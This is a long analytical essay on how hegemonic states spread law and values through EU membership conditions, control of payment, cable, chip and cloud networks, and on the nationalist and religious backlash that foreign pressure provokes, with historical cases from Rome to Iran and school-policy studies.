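When Britain was the strongest power, Japan copied its naval methods but not its form of government. Rulers who can choose what to copy will tend to pick whatever strengthens the state and keeps them in charge.

Even Japan was under some pressure. From 1858, Western powers with warships nearby obtained treaties that limited Japan's tariffs and let foreigners accused of crimes be tried by their own consuls. Japan adopted its civil code partly to end these consular courts, which Britain agreed to give up in 1894 and which closed in 1899. The code is still in force, although Japan rewrote the parts on family law after 1945. The constitution of 1889 lasted until an American-drafted one replaced it in 1947.

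### Reward: joining the European Union

The European Union has offered the largest political reward of recent decades. In 1993 it told the former communist countries that they could join if they had stable democratic institutions, the rule of law, protection for minorities and a working market economy. They would also have to adopt all EU law.

The EU threatened nobody with force, so its eastern enlargement is a fairly clear test of reward. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier (2004) concluded that the offer of membership worked where it was credible and the ruling party could meet the conditions without endangering its own power. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, would not risk his power to meet them, and in 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks. Parties that wanted to join replaced him after the 1998 election, and Slovakia entered in 2004 with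 Hungary and eight other countries.

Once a country had joined, the EU could no longer withhold membership. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, wrote a new constitution, changed the election rules and gained control of much of the press. In the V-Dem Institute's ratings, Hungary stopped being a democracy in 2018. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other governments first agree that it has seriously breached the EU's values, and Poland promised to protect Hungary.

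Money gave the EU more leverage, but a reward loses force when the recipient has something to withhold in return. The EU froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds in December 2022. A year later, after Hungary changed its court system, the EU gave it access to about €10 billion in other funds, just as Orbán was threatening to block aid to Ukraine.

Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026 and elected Péter Magyar, who had promised to recover the frozen EU funds. The funds still mattered, but their influence came through an election that the opposition could win even though Orbán had tilted it in his favour. Hungary is also just one of the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004. Estonia, for example, has remained a secure democracy.

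### What lasts under each kind of influence

Force can change a whole government in weeks, but only where an army can go, and the results vary greatly. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten (2013) found that governments installed from abroad did not, on average, make countries more democratic. The exceptions were mostly countries that were already fairly rich and had few ethnic divisions. West Germany and Japan fit this description, and both had held competitive elections before their dictatorships. An imposed institution outlasts the occupation when local people come to want it, as the Belgians wanted Napoleon's code.

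Rewards reach further than force and can change domestic law deeply, as they did in the countries that joined the EU. These changes are secure only while the rewards continue, or once enough people at home would lose from a reversal. Competition spreads commercial rules widely, and countries keep them as long as their rivals do, but it has done much less for political rights.

Emulation has had the widest reach, and its effects have often lasted the longest. Roman law in Germany and German law in Japan both outlived the states they came from. How deeply emulation changes the borrower is less certain, because the borrower decides what to take and how seriously to apply it. A hegemon that relies on emulation therefore has little control over which of its values spread. Foreign elites would keep the values they did not choose to borrow, without supervision, only if their beliefs changed, and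 there is no reliable record of how often that has happened.

Earlier hegemons needed local support partly because they could not keep paying and threatening forever. An AI-dominant state might be able to do both for much longer, so foreign governments could keep its institutions for generations without believing in them. AI systems might also change people's beliefs by persuading them directly.

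## Money, communications and standards: control through shared networks

A dominant state needs fewer resources to threaten or reward foreigners who already depend on something it controls. To punish a distant enemy, a government can send warships, or it can order banks in its own financial centre to stop handling the enemy's payments. Stopping payments requires no troops abroad or help from local elites, as long as the payments pass through places where the government's law applies.

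### How a network becomes a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary business decisions concentrate networks in a few centres. Banks prefer a messaging system that many other banks already use, so the most widely used one keeps gaining members. Operators save money by sending traffic through a few centres, and the firms there learn faster because they handle more business. A monopoly can form without anyone planning it, and once it exists, a member loses by leaving unless many others leave at the same time.

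Farrell and Newman call the most heavily connected points in a network hubs. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. The state can also use the hub as a chokepoint and shut others out. They call using either power to coerce "weaponized interdependence". This kind of coercion reaches further than an ordinary trade ban. If the United States refuses to buy Iranian oil, Iran can sell to Japan, but if the United States controls how Japan pays, it can obstruct that sale too.

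A state also needs laws and agencies that let it use a hub. Much of the internet's traffic passes through American companies, and American intelligence agencies have collected a great deal of it. But the US government had few legal means of ordering those companies to cut off whole countries, and it believed that an open internet would spread democracy and help American business. It therefore used its position far more for surveillance than for exclusion. It defended open technical standards for the same reasons, and kept the system of website names under a private body in California when other governments wanted an international organisation to run it.

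Earlier theorists, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected networks to gain more hubs and become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman's histories of banking and the internet suggest the opposite. They offer these histories only as a first check on their theory, and both cover networks that American and European firms built, so they don't show how common such hubs are. The theory doesn't apply to goods such as wheat, which many sellers can supply without shared infrastructure.

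### Roman roads

By 117 CE the Roman Empire had about 80,000 kilometres of paved road. Soldiers built the main routes to move and supply armies. The Via Appia, begun in 312 BCE, linked Rome to its troops at Capua during a war with the Samnites. Traders soon used the roads too, though the army had priority. Rome reserved the horses and lodgings of its official post for people with a permit, but it could not easily keep everyone else off the roads.

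*Roman Roads to Prosperity* (Dalgaard, Kaarsen and colleagues, 2021) finds that areas of the former empire with denser Roman roads now have more modern roads, more people and brighter lights at night, which satellites can measure and economists use as a sign of economic activity. The paper divides the empire's territory into cells of one degree of latitude by one of longitude, keeps the 693 that contained a major Roman road, and compares cells within the same modern country and language area.

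Perhaps the Romans built more roads in places that would have prospered anyway. One way to check is to compare Europe, where people kept using carts, with North Africa and the Middle East, where they gave up carts for camels between about the fourth and sixth centuries. An imperial price list of 301 implies that moving a load by ox cart cost about 20 per cent more than by camel. Caravans did not need paved roads, which fell into disrepair there, and wheeled transport returned only in modern times.

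In 500 CE, places with denser Roman roads had more major settlements, both in Europe and in North Africa and the Middle East. Today, Roman road density predicts prosperity in Europe but not reliably in the other region, where it does not predict the location of modern roads either. If the Romans had merely picked good sites, the link with prosperity should have survived in both regions. The test is clever but not conclusive, because a statistically insignificant result does not prove that the roads had no effect there. Dalgaard and colleagues also cannot tell whether roads made Europe richer overall or only drew people and business from places without them.

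Rome's roads gave it no lasting power over the people who used them. Frankish kings could march along them as easily as Roman legions had, and after the western empire fell nobody in Rome could close the road from Lyon to the Rhine.

### British cables, credit and insurance

Britain had networks it could close. In 1892 British companies owned two-thirds of the world's telegraph cables, according to *All-Red Line* (Bruton, 2015). Lloyd's of London was the most important insurer of merchant ships. More than 90 per cent of world trade went by sea, and *The Fourth Fighting Service* (Connolly, 2024) reports that British ships carried, and London financed, more than half of it.

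London's banks earned fees from trade that never passed through Britain. A Brazilian who sold coffee to a German merchant might accept a bill of exchange, a written promise to pay a sum in pounds after, say, three months. A London firm called an acceptance house guaranteed the bill for a fee. Because other banks trusted the guarantee, the Brazilian could sell the bill at a small discount and get his money immediately.

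From about 1905 British naval officers considered how to use this position against Germany. A government committee under Lord Desart studied the question in 1911 and 1912. It was alarmed to hear from financial witnesses that acceptance houses had guaranteed so many German bills that they might fail if Germans stopped paying. The committee recommended that Britain stop all trade with Germany when war began but leave the City of London, its financial district, alone. Connolly relies heavily on the historian Nicholas Lambert, who argues that economic warfare had by then become central to British strategy. Other historians doubt that the government ever had such a settled plan.

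The financial system broke down before Britain could use it against Germany. In the last week of July 1914, fear of war led investors everywhere to demand cash, and foreign debtors could not get money to London. Every major stock exchange closed. The British government postponed payment on bills and covered the Bank of England against losses on the bills it bought. It also took on 80 per cent of the war risk on British merchant ships, because shipowners might otherwise have kept them in port. On 5 August it banned British subjects from trading with Germany or insuring German property. Britain shut Germany out of London's credit and insurance markets, but it had to rescue both markets with public money.

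The cables were easier to use as a weapon. In 1911 British officials calculated that an enemy would need to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford. Germany had far fewer. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* recounts that the cable ship *Alert* left Dover early on 5 August 1914 and within hours had cut almost all of Germany's links with the outside world. Britain also put 180 censors in its telegraph offices at home and 400 in 120 stations abroad. They handled 80 million messages during the war.

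Germany then had to send many messages by routes that Britain could read. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram offering Mexico an alliance and the return of territory in the United States. Britain intercepted the telegram, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

Britain had spare cables, so it lost little by cutting Germany's, whereas every unpaid German bill left a London firm with a loss. Neither cable-cutting nor financial pressure brought the quick victory some planners had hoped for. Germany invested in wireless telegraphy to avoid relying on British cables, and Britain's share of the world's cables had fallen to 42.7 per cent by 1923.

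### Dollar clearing and SWIFT

Suppose an Indian refinery buys oil from a company in Dubai and agrees to pay in dollars. Neither company's bank has an account at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, so each bank keeps dollars with a large bank in New York, called its correspondent.

The refinery's bank in Mumbai instructs its New York correspondent to pay. The correspondent checks the names against American sanctions lists and deducts the money from the Mumbai bank's account. It then pays the Dubai bank's correspondent, usually through the Clearing House Interbank Payments System (CHIPS), which offsets payments between large banks so that they transfer only the difference. The Dubai bank's correspondent credits the Dubai bank's account, and the Dubai bank credits the oil company. In this process, called dollar clearing, the payment takes place in the United States and American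 law applies to it, even though the oil never comes near the country.

Banks send most international payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries messages between them but holds no money. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 SWIFT refused to share its records with an international body against money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for them, which SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury searched the records for terrorists' money, and the programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006.

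The United States can also threaten banks that have no office there, because it can forbid New York banks to hold accounts for them. Few international banks would risk losing those accounts to keep one customer. In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to moving money through New York for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

### The sanctions on Iran

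In March 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks because of Iran's nuclear programme. The US Senate had been considering sanctions on SWIFT itself. Farrell and Newman doubt that either the US or the EU could easily have cut off the banks alone, since SWIFT was in Europe and the EU was slow to act without American pressure.

Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The loss of SWIFT was only one cause, because Europe also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 and Washington pressed Asian countries to buy less. The economists Dario Laudati and Hashem Pesaran (2023) used newspaper coverage to measure how severe sanctions on Iran were from 1989 to 2019. They estimated that without sanctions Iran's economy would have grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year instead of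 about 3 per cent, but their method also cannot separate the effect of financial sanctions from that of other sanctions.

When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, its negotiators insisted on regaining access to SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. The EU objected and forbade European companies to obey them, but many did, because American control over payments had more influence on them than their own governments did. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project in Iran, and SWIFT suspended Iranian banks, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system.

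It had much less influence on what the Iranian government wanted. From 2019 Iran exceeded the agreed limits one after another, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. Ordinary Iranians did not adopt the American view either. In a Gallup poll of December 2012, 47 per cent held the United States most responsible for the sanctions and 10 per cent their own government, while 63 per cent wanted the nuclear programme to continue. Some may have been afraid to criticise their rulers by telephone. Still, the poll suggests that people can suffer badly from exclusion without blaming the government the sanctions were meant to punish.

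Control over payments suits narrow demands on companies that have a lot to lose, because a bank can comply by rejecting a payment and an inspector can check that it did. It is a poor way to spread political values, because nobody can inspect a belief in the same way.

### Building a way around the dollar

Each use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to avoid it, but good alternatives are hard to build. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to let Europeans trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Most European companies cared more about the American market than the Iranian one.

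China has gone much further with its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, which opened in 2015 and clears payments in yuan. Russia gained a strong reason to use the yuan in 2022, when Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and several of its banks lost access to SWIFT. The Chinese system handled 175 trillion yuan (about $24 trillion) in 2024, 43 per cent more than the year before. That is roughly $90 billion per working day, or about a twentieth of what passes through CHIPS. Many users of the Chinese system still send their payment instructions by SWIFT.

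The dollar's share of the world's foreign-exchange reserves fell from about 71 per cent in 2000 to 57 per cent in September 2025, by the International Monetary Fund's count. The yuan's share was about 2 per cent. Most of the fall came before 2022, so the sanctions on Russia cannot explain it, and much of the money went into smaller currencies such as the Australian and Canadian dollars. In April 2025 the dollar was still on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

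Russia and Iran need only a few banks that have no business in New York and are willing to handle their trade. The yuan does not have to replace the dollar everywhere, so these averages can hide the banks that matter most for coercion.

### Advanced chips

AI depends on a supply chain in which a few companies control essential steps. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and its most advanced work requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Nvidia also benefits from its own software standard, CUDA. Programmers have written AI software for CUDA for nearly two decades, so a buyer who switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite and retest programs.

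In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, much as American law covers a payment from Mumbai to Dubai when it passes through New York.

American policy has since changed repeatedly. In January 2025 President Biden's government announced limits on how many chips most countries could buy, and Trump's government scrapped them in May. Trump's government had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April, and it allowed them again in August in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules for considering those sales case by case.

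American export controls have limited China's supply of AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The controls also gave China a reason to stop buying American chips even when it could. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from ordering Nvidia's H20 chip, and Reuters reported that the government had banned foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

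China also has a chokepoint, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It restricted their export in 2025. After Trump met Xi Jinping that October, China suspended its broadest controls for a year.

An export ban on Nvidia chips slows a rival's growth, but its data centres can keep using the chips they already have. Exclusion from dollar payments is more immediate, because a bank that loses access to New York cannot send dollars the next morning.

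### Cloud services and models

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet, is easier to cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara's staff lost their email, although India had imposed no sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

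The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court nevertheless decided later in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

Companies that sell access to AI models can refuse customers too. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked users in China from connecting their software to its models. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred companies more than half owned by Chinese interests, wherever they operated. Both companies made these decisions themselves, though in line with American policy. Chinese developers responded to OpenAI's announcement by offering its customers discounts to switch.

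Switching was possible because a model's usefulness depends less on how many others use it than a payment system's does. A bank needs the system that other banks use, but a Brazilian hospital can use any model that works, even if no other hospital has it. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work, and the developer cannot take back the copy. The power gained by excluding foreigners from a leading model therefore depends mostly on how much better that model is than the alternatives and how soon rivals can copy it.

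### The American AI export programme

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" AI exports. Groups of companies propose packages of chips and data centres, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can support approved packages with loans and diplomacy. The aim is for foreign countries to adopt American technology before they adopt China's. A country that buys everything from one group of suppliers would find it harder to replace any single part.

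In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains with friendly countries. Jacob Helberg, the official responsible, wanted "aligned partners" to build everything from energy and minerals to models (quoted in Yew et al.).

In return for access to American AI, G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, changed its suppliers and accepted oversight. It agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's state company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting rules. The United States did not make elections a condition of the sale, and the Emirates remained a federation of monarchies without political parties.

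### Attempts at AI sovereignty

Many governments now want AI that no foreign state can switch off. India has committed about $1.1 billion to public computing and Indian models, Canada has a strategy for domestic computing, and the EU wants its own cloud services. Singapore and Rwanda wrote a guide that advises small states to pool their demand and talent. The sums are modest compared with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone planned to spend on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year.

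Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, argue that such independence is always a matter of degree. They work for the consulting company Accenture but write in a personal capacity. In their model, a government chooses how open to be to foreign AI, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully connected). Openness brings benefits that gradually level off, while its risks rise steadily. Their condition for the best level can be solved as:

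openness = (1 − α)g ÷ λp − 1 ÷ k

Here α is the weight the government gives to self-reliance, g is the size of the benefits, k sets how quickly they level off, p is the harm from being exposed, and λ is how much the government worries about it. With invented values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 10, p = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the best level is about 0.57. If a foreign supplier cuts off a neighbour and λ doubles, it falls to about 0.23. Nobody can measure these quantities, so only the direction of the change means much. The model also treats the risk as fixed, although a supplier could reduce it by credibly promising not to cut customers off.

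Much of what governments buy as sovereign AI still comes from abroad. Nvidia sells "sovereign" data centres, and American companies sell "sovereign" clouds that keep data inside the customer's borders. Yew and colleagues compare these contracts to the concessions under which American and British companies once controlled Middle Eastern oil. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because the AI companies are selling a resource to the host countries rather than obtaining one from them.

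Seizing a data centre would give a government less lasting control than nationalising an oil field. When oil-producing states eventually nationalised their fields, the oil was still in the ground after the foreign companies left. A seized data centre's chips would be outdated within a few years, and the government would need the same foreign companies, or a rival power's, to replace them.

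## Nationalist and religious backlash

Washington could shut Iran's banks out of dollar payments, but most Iranians Gallup surveyed in 2012 still wanted the nuclear programme to continue. Pressure can also provoke a backlash.

A foreign reform may take income or rank from people who have followers, such as priests, judges and landowners. If it also forces believers to break a religious rule, obeying it becomes a sin, and that objection is hard to offset with money. Opponents with little else in common, such as a merchant angry about taxes and a cleric afraid of losing his courts, can then join the same movement to defend the faith.

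Foreign support can also discredit local people who already wanted the reform. In 2002 an Islamic court in northern Nigeria sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery, and people around the world campaigned to save her. An appeal court freed her the next year. According to openDemocracy's *Backlash unintended consequences of western human rights intervention*, the Nigerian women's rights activists who had fought for her still faced harassment from opponents who called them Western puppets and spies.

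### Judaea against Rome

Rome usually tolerated Jewish practice. Jews did not have to worship the emperor, and priests at the Temple in Jerusalem offered sacrifices for his welfare instead. Around 40 CE, Caligula ordered the governor of Syria to put a statue of the emperor in the Temple. Crowds of Jews protested, and the governor stalled until Caligula's assassination ended the matter.

War came in 66, after the governor of Judaea took money from the Temple treasury and his troops killed people in Jerusalem. Priests stopped the sacrifices for the emperor, which amounted to a declaration of revolt. Religion was not the only cause, since rebels also burned the archive of debt records. Martin Goodman argues in *The Ruling Class of Judaea* (1987) that Rome had relied on rich men whom few Judaeans respected, so these intermediaries could not calm the population during the crisis.

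Roman soldiers destroyed the Temple in 70, and Jews across the empire then had to pay their Temple tax to the temple of Jupiter in Rome instead. Jews in Egypt, Cyrene and Cyprus revolted in 115, and Simon bar Kokhba led another revolt in Judaea in 132. The historian Cassius Dio attributed the Judaean revolt to the emperor Hadrian's plan for a Roman colony on the site of Jerusalem, with its own temple to Jupiter. A less reliable ancient biography attributes it to a ban on circumcision, but historians disagree about whether any such ban came before the revolt or was a punishment for it. Dio's figure of 580,000 Jews killed in the fighting is probably too high, but the destruction was enormous. Hadrian barred Jews from Jerusalem and renamed the province Syria Palaestina.

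The rebels lost their city, but Rome did not convert the survivors to Roman religion. The next emperor let Jews circumcise their sons again, and rabbis developed a form of Judaism that needed no Temple. Few other provincials faced this conflict, because people who already worshipped many gods could worship the emperor too.

### India in 1857

The East India Company banned the burning of widows in 1829, protected the inheritances of converts to Christianity in 1850 and let Hindu widows remarry in 1856. That year it also annexed Awadh, the kingdom many of its soldiers came from, and required new recruits to the Bengal army to serve overseas, which high-caste Hindus feared would pollute them. Soldiers then heard that the cartridges they had to bite open for a new rifle were greased with cow fat, which would defile a Hindu, and pig fat, which would defile a Muslim.

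In May 1857 a court martial at Meerut jailed 85 men who had refused the cartridges. Their comrades freed them, killed British officers and civilians, and marched to Delhi, where they proclaimed the elderly Mughal emperor their leader. Hindu soldiers fought to restore a Muslim dynasty, and rebel leaders called on Hindus and Muslims to defend both religions. Landlords in Awadh who had lost villages under a new British land settlement joined the revolt. The historian Eric Stokes traced much of the rural revolt to land, taxes and local rivalries, which varied greatly between districts.

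The rebellion stayed mostly in the north. Sikh soldiers helped Britain suppress it, and most English-educated Indians did not join. Afterwards the Crown took over from the Company, and Queen Victoria renounced any wish to impose Christian beliefs on her Indian subjects. The government returned land to many of Awadh's landlords and stopped annexing princely states. But it kept the ban on burning widows and went ahead with the penal code. It retreated much more on religion and the family than on public law.

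In 1891, India's British government raised the age of consent for girls from ten to twelve after a child bride died from injuries her husband caused. Bal Gangadhar Tilak, a newspaper editor, argued that foreigners should not change Hindu marriage, and the campaign helped make him a leading nationalist. An Indian legislator, Har Bilas Sarda, proposed the minimum age for marriage that India's legislature set in 1929, so opponents could not so easily call that law foreign.

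### Iran in 1979

The United States armed and advised Iran's monarch, Mohammad Reza Shah, after the coup of 1953, though it never governed the country. In 1963 the Shah began to redistribute land and gave women the vote. Many clerics opposed both measures, and Ruhollah Khomeini became the best known of them. The next year, Iran's parliament exempted American military staff from Iranian courts. Khomeini told his followers that the law ranked Iranians below an American dog, and the Shah exiled him.

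Secular critics also complained. The writer Jalal Al-e Ahmad had popularised the word *gharbzadegi*, roughly "intoxication with the West", for what he saw as Iran's dependence on foreign machines and manners. Both clerics and left-wing students could use it. In 1976 the Shah replaced the Islamic calendar with one dated from the ancient Persian king Cyrus, which offended believers and brought no practical benefit.

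Protests spread across Iran during 1978. Clerics, shopkeepers, students, communists and liberals marched together, and striking workers cut off most oil exports. The Shah left in January 1979. In a referendum that spring, 98 per cent of voters chose an Islamic republic, according to the official count. Khomeini quickly suspended a law that had given women more rights in divorce. By 1983 women had to cover their hair in public.

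Liberals who had helped win Iran's revolution soon lost power. In November 1979 students seized the American embassy, and the moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, resigned. The students published embassy papers that recorded politicians' contacts with American diplomats. A court used such papers to convict Bazargan's former deputy, Abbas Amir-Entezam, of spying, and he spent many years in prison.

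The Iranian revolution was only partly a rejection of American values. Many protesters hated the Shah's secret police and wanted free elections, and the new state kept an elected parliament and women's right to vote. The sociologist Charles Kurzman also doubts that grievances explain the timing. In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), he argues that many people joined only once they believed enough others would.

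### Liberal ideas against their sponsors

Indian nationalists often opposed British rule because they accepted British political ideas. The 72 delegates who founded the Indian National Congress in Bombay in 1885 were mostly lawyers, journalists and other professionals, and English was their common language. They asked for more elected members on the governor's councils and for civil service entrance examinations to be held in India as well as London. One of them, Dadabhai Naoroji, won a seat in the British Parliament in 1892. He calculated that pensions, salaries and other payments drained India's wealth to Britain, and published his case as *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901).

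Naoroji's title put British officials in the awkward position of having to give Indians what British principles seemed to require or explain why those principles did not apply to Indians. Mohandas Gandhi thought this appeal to British principles conceded too much, and in 1909 he mocked nationalists who wanted "English rule without the Englishman". Yet when Congress demanded full independence in January 1930, it borrowed for its pledge the American Declaration of Independence's claim that a people has the right to alter or abolish an oppressive government. By then Gandhi had cut the party's membership fee and organised it by language, so its message reached people who knew no English.

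President Woodrow Wilson gave nationalists another argument in 1918 when he endorsed self-determination, though he was thinking mainly of Europe. Historian Erez Manela's *The Wilsonian Moment* (2007) describes how Egyptians, Indians, Chinese and Koreans tried to claim it for themselves. Britain deported the Egyptian leader Saad Zaghloul when he tried to take Egypt's case to the Paris peace conference, and a national uprising followed. In 1945 Ho Chi Minh opened Vietnam's declaration of independence with a passage from the American one, but the United States later paid for much of France's war against him.

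By 1960 the newly independent states were numerous enough to write the rule on self-determination themselves. The UN General Assembly declared, by 89 votes to none, that all peoples had a right to it. Britain, France and the United States had promoted this liberal idea, but it had spread further than they wanted and to their disadvantage, and they abstained.

### Schools and identity

Revolts are the most visible cases of backlash, so they cannot show how often pressure causes it. Economists and political scientists have looked for better evidence in schools, comparing children who experienced a new policy with similar children who did not.

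In 1919 Ohio and Indiana banned German from elementary schools, including private and church schools. Neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky had no such law. Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, found that German-American men affected by the ban as children were more likely to marry within their ethnic group, gave their own children more German names and were less likely to volunteer for the Second World War.

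*Backlash* (Fouka 2016), an earlier version, describes the design in detail. Fouka compared men young enough to be at school under the ban with older men, and checked whether the two age groups differed as much in states without a ban. For names and marriage, she began with 30,987 sons of German immigrants in border counties in the 1920 census and traced 14,593 of them to a later census. The change in names was equivalent to choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. Marriage within the group rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. In army records, volunteering fell by 7 to 9 points, a large drop because only 13 per cent of the younger men volunteered.

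The result for marriage is fragile. It had the opposite sign until Fouka controlled for the size of the local German population. Warren, in *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, reports an effect of only about one point for another version of the paper. That version also showed a drop of about ten points in volunteering. The comparison has two states on each side, so some other local event could also have affected the results.

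The backlash was strongest among men with two German parents and weaker, or even reversed, among those with one. It was also stronger where there were more Lutherans, whose churches often taught in German. These differences suggest that parents made up at home and in church for what the school had removed. Fouka and Reich (2024), in *Nation Building and AI*, add that attendance at Lutheran Sunday schools rose after the ban.

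Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer studied English-only laws across the United States and found very little average effect on immigrants' English, schooling or military service. By Warren's account, the laws improved literacy among some children, such as those whose parents could not speak English. Most immigrant children were assimilating quickly without the laws. Such a law can therefore have almost no effect on immigrants in general and still alienate a group it singles out.

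Alsace-Lorraine offers evidence over a longer period. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and the new border cut through old administrative districts. France recovered the territory in 1918, sorted its people by descent and expelled many Germans. Germany held it again from 1940 to 1944. *The Origins of Common Identity* (2022), by Sirus Dehdari and Kai Gehring, compares places just on either side of the 1871 border. Decades later, people on the side that had changed hands had a stronger regional identity and were more supportive of regional decision-making. The difference was largest among the first generations after 1945. The comparison cannot easily separate the effects of repression from those of everything else that came with repeated changes of ruler, including separate local laws. Under one of those laws, the state still pays clergy in the region. The French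 government tried to extend its separation of church and state there in 1924, but protests made it give up.

Between 1973 and 1980, President Suharto's government in Indonesia used oil money to open more than 61,000 state primary schools with a single secular curriculum, and religious organisations responded by building their own schools. In *Religion, Education, and the State*, Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx (2025) used records of nearly 220,000 secular and 160,000 Islamic schools to compare areas that received more of the new state schools with areas that received fewer, before and after the programme. They found that more Islamic schools opened where the state had built more. Local Muslims paid for the Islamic schools with donations, which grew when the price of rice rose, and with religious endowments that the state could not easily take.

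Islamic primary schools still lost pupils to state schools. But more children finished primary school, and the government had too few secondary places for them, so many continued at an Islamic secondary school. Overall, the school-building programme made children more likely to attend a formal Islamic school at some stage. As adults, they read Arabic better and practised their religion more, but were no more likely to support the official secular ideology or use the national language. Suharto's party also lost ground at first where the state had built more schools.

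Some of this was backlash. Bazzi and colleagues find signs that the new Islamic schools in those areas taught more religion, although they could have copied the state's curriculum to attract pupils. Some of it happened because families wanted a secondary school and found an Islamic one nearby. The state had also built more schools where Islamic education was already strong. Bazzi and colleagues adjust for this, but the adjustment may not remove the whole difference.

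### When foreign criticism backfires

A government can also press for its values by publicly condemning another government. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman draws on data from many countries, survey experiments and case studies to argue that the result depends on the relationship between the two. Criticism from an ally matters to the target because it wants to keep the friendship. An enemy has little to lose by criticizing, and the target's leaders can gain at home by defying it.

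An essay in Public Seminar gives a small example. In 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, a jailed dissident. Some people in China responded by suggesting a "Snowden Street" for the American embassy in Beijing, after the man who had revealed American surveillance, which did not require anyone to discuss Liu's imprisonment.

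Leaders may even invite criticism. In CISAC's interview *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman suggests that Russia's law against "gay propaganda" was probably an example, since Western outrage was predictable and probably helped Vladimir Putin at home. Inside Story points out that ordinary citizens can react as their leaders hope, because some take condemnation of their government as an attack on their country.

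Governments that rivals condemn most are often already the most repressive, and they might have become more repressive even without the condemnation. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who reads the criticism, but they measure opinions rather than arrests. It is therefore safer to claim that shaming often fails than that it usually makes repression worse.

### When pressure succeeds

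Many groups under pressure did assimilate. Gauls rebelled in 21 and 69 CE, but their descendants spoke Latin. Most Americans of German descent speak no German. Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, lists school policies that changed identities as the state intended in France and Catalonia, and others that backfired in Turkey and among Polish speakers in Prussia.

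France is the clearest success in using schools to build national identity. An 1833 law required municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants to open a school, which lets researchers compare places just above and below that size. Fouka and Reich report that the schools spread French and strengthened national identity for more than a century. The effect was larger where education paid better, for example in places that had adopted steam engines. Learning French also gave people access to government jobs.

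Fouka and Reich conclude from such cases that backlash is less likely when the new identity is close to the old one, when it brings real opportunities and when the state enforces its policy strictly. For example, a peasant's son who can become a clerk by learning French has a reason to learn it that a ban on his dialect would not give him. The claim about strictness is doubtful, because France and Germany both enforced their policies harshly in Alsace-Lorraine and still met backlash.

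Teachers can also block a policy. In the 1970s Finnish officials tried out Marxist history lessons in one municipality, and teachers refused to give them to the older pupils. Fouka and Reich speculate that AI could let a ministry produce lessons that depend less on teachers, and that parents might tolerate the political content if the teaching were good enough. But lessons tailored to each child would reduce the shared experience that helped schools create nations.

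Nationalists who won independence often kept much of what the empire had built, including its courts and its language. In 1964 African governments agreed to respect the borders they had inherited, although European officials had drawn many of them with little regard for the people who lived there. Morocco and Somalia objected because they claimed land from their neighbours. A general revision of borders would have threatened the territory of most other states.

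### Which values meet the most resistance

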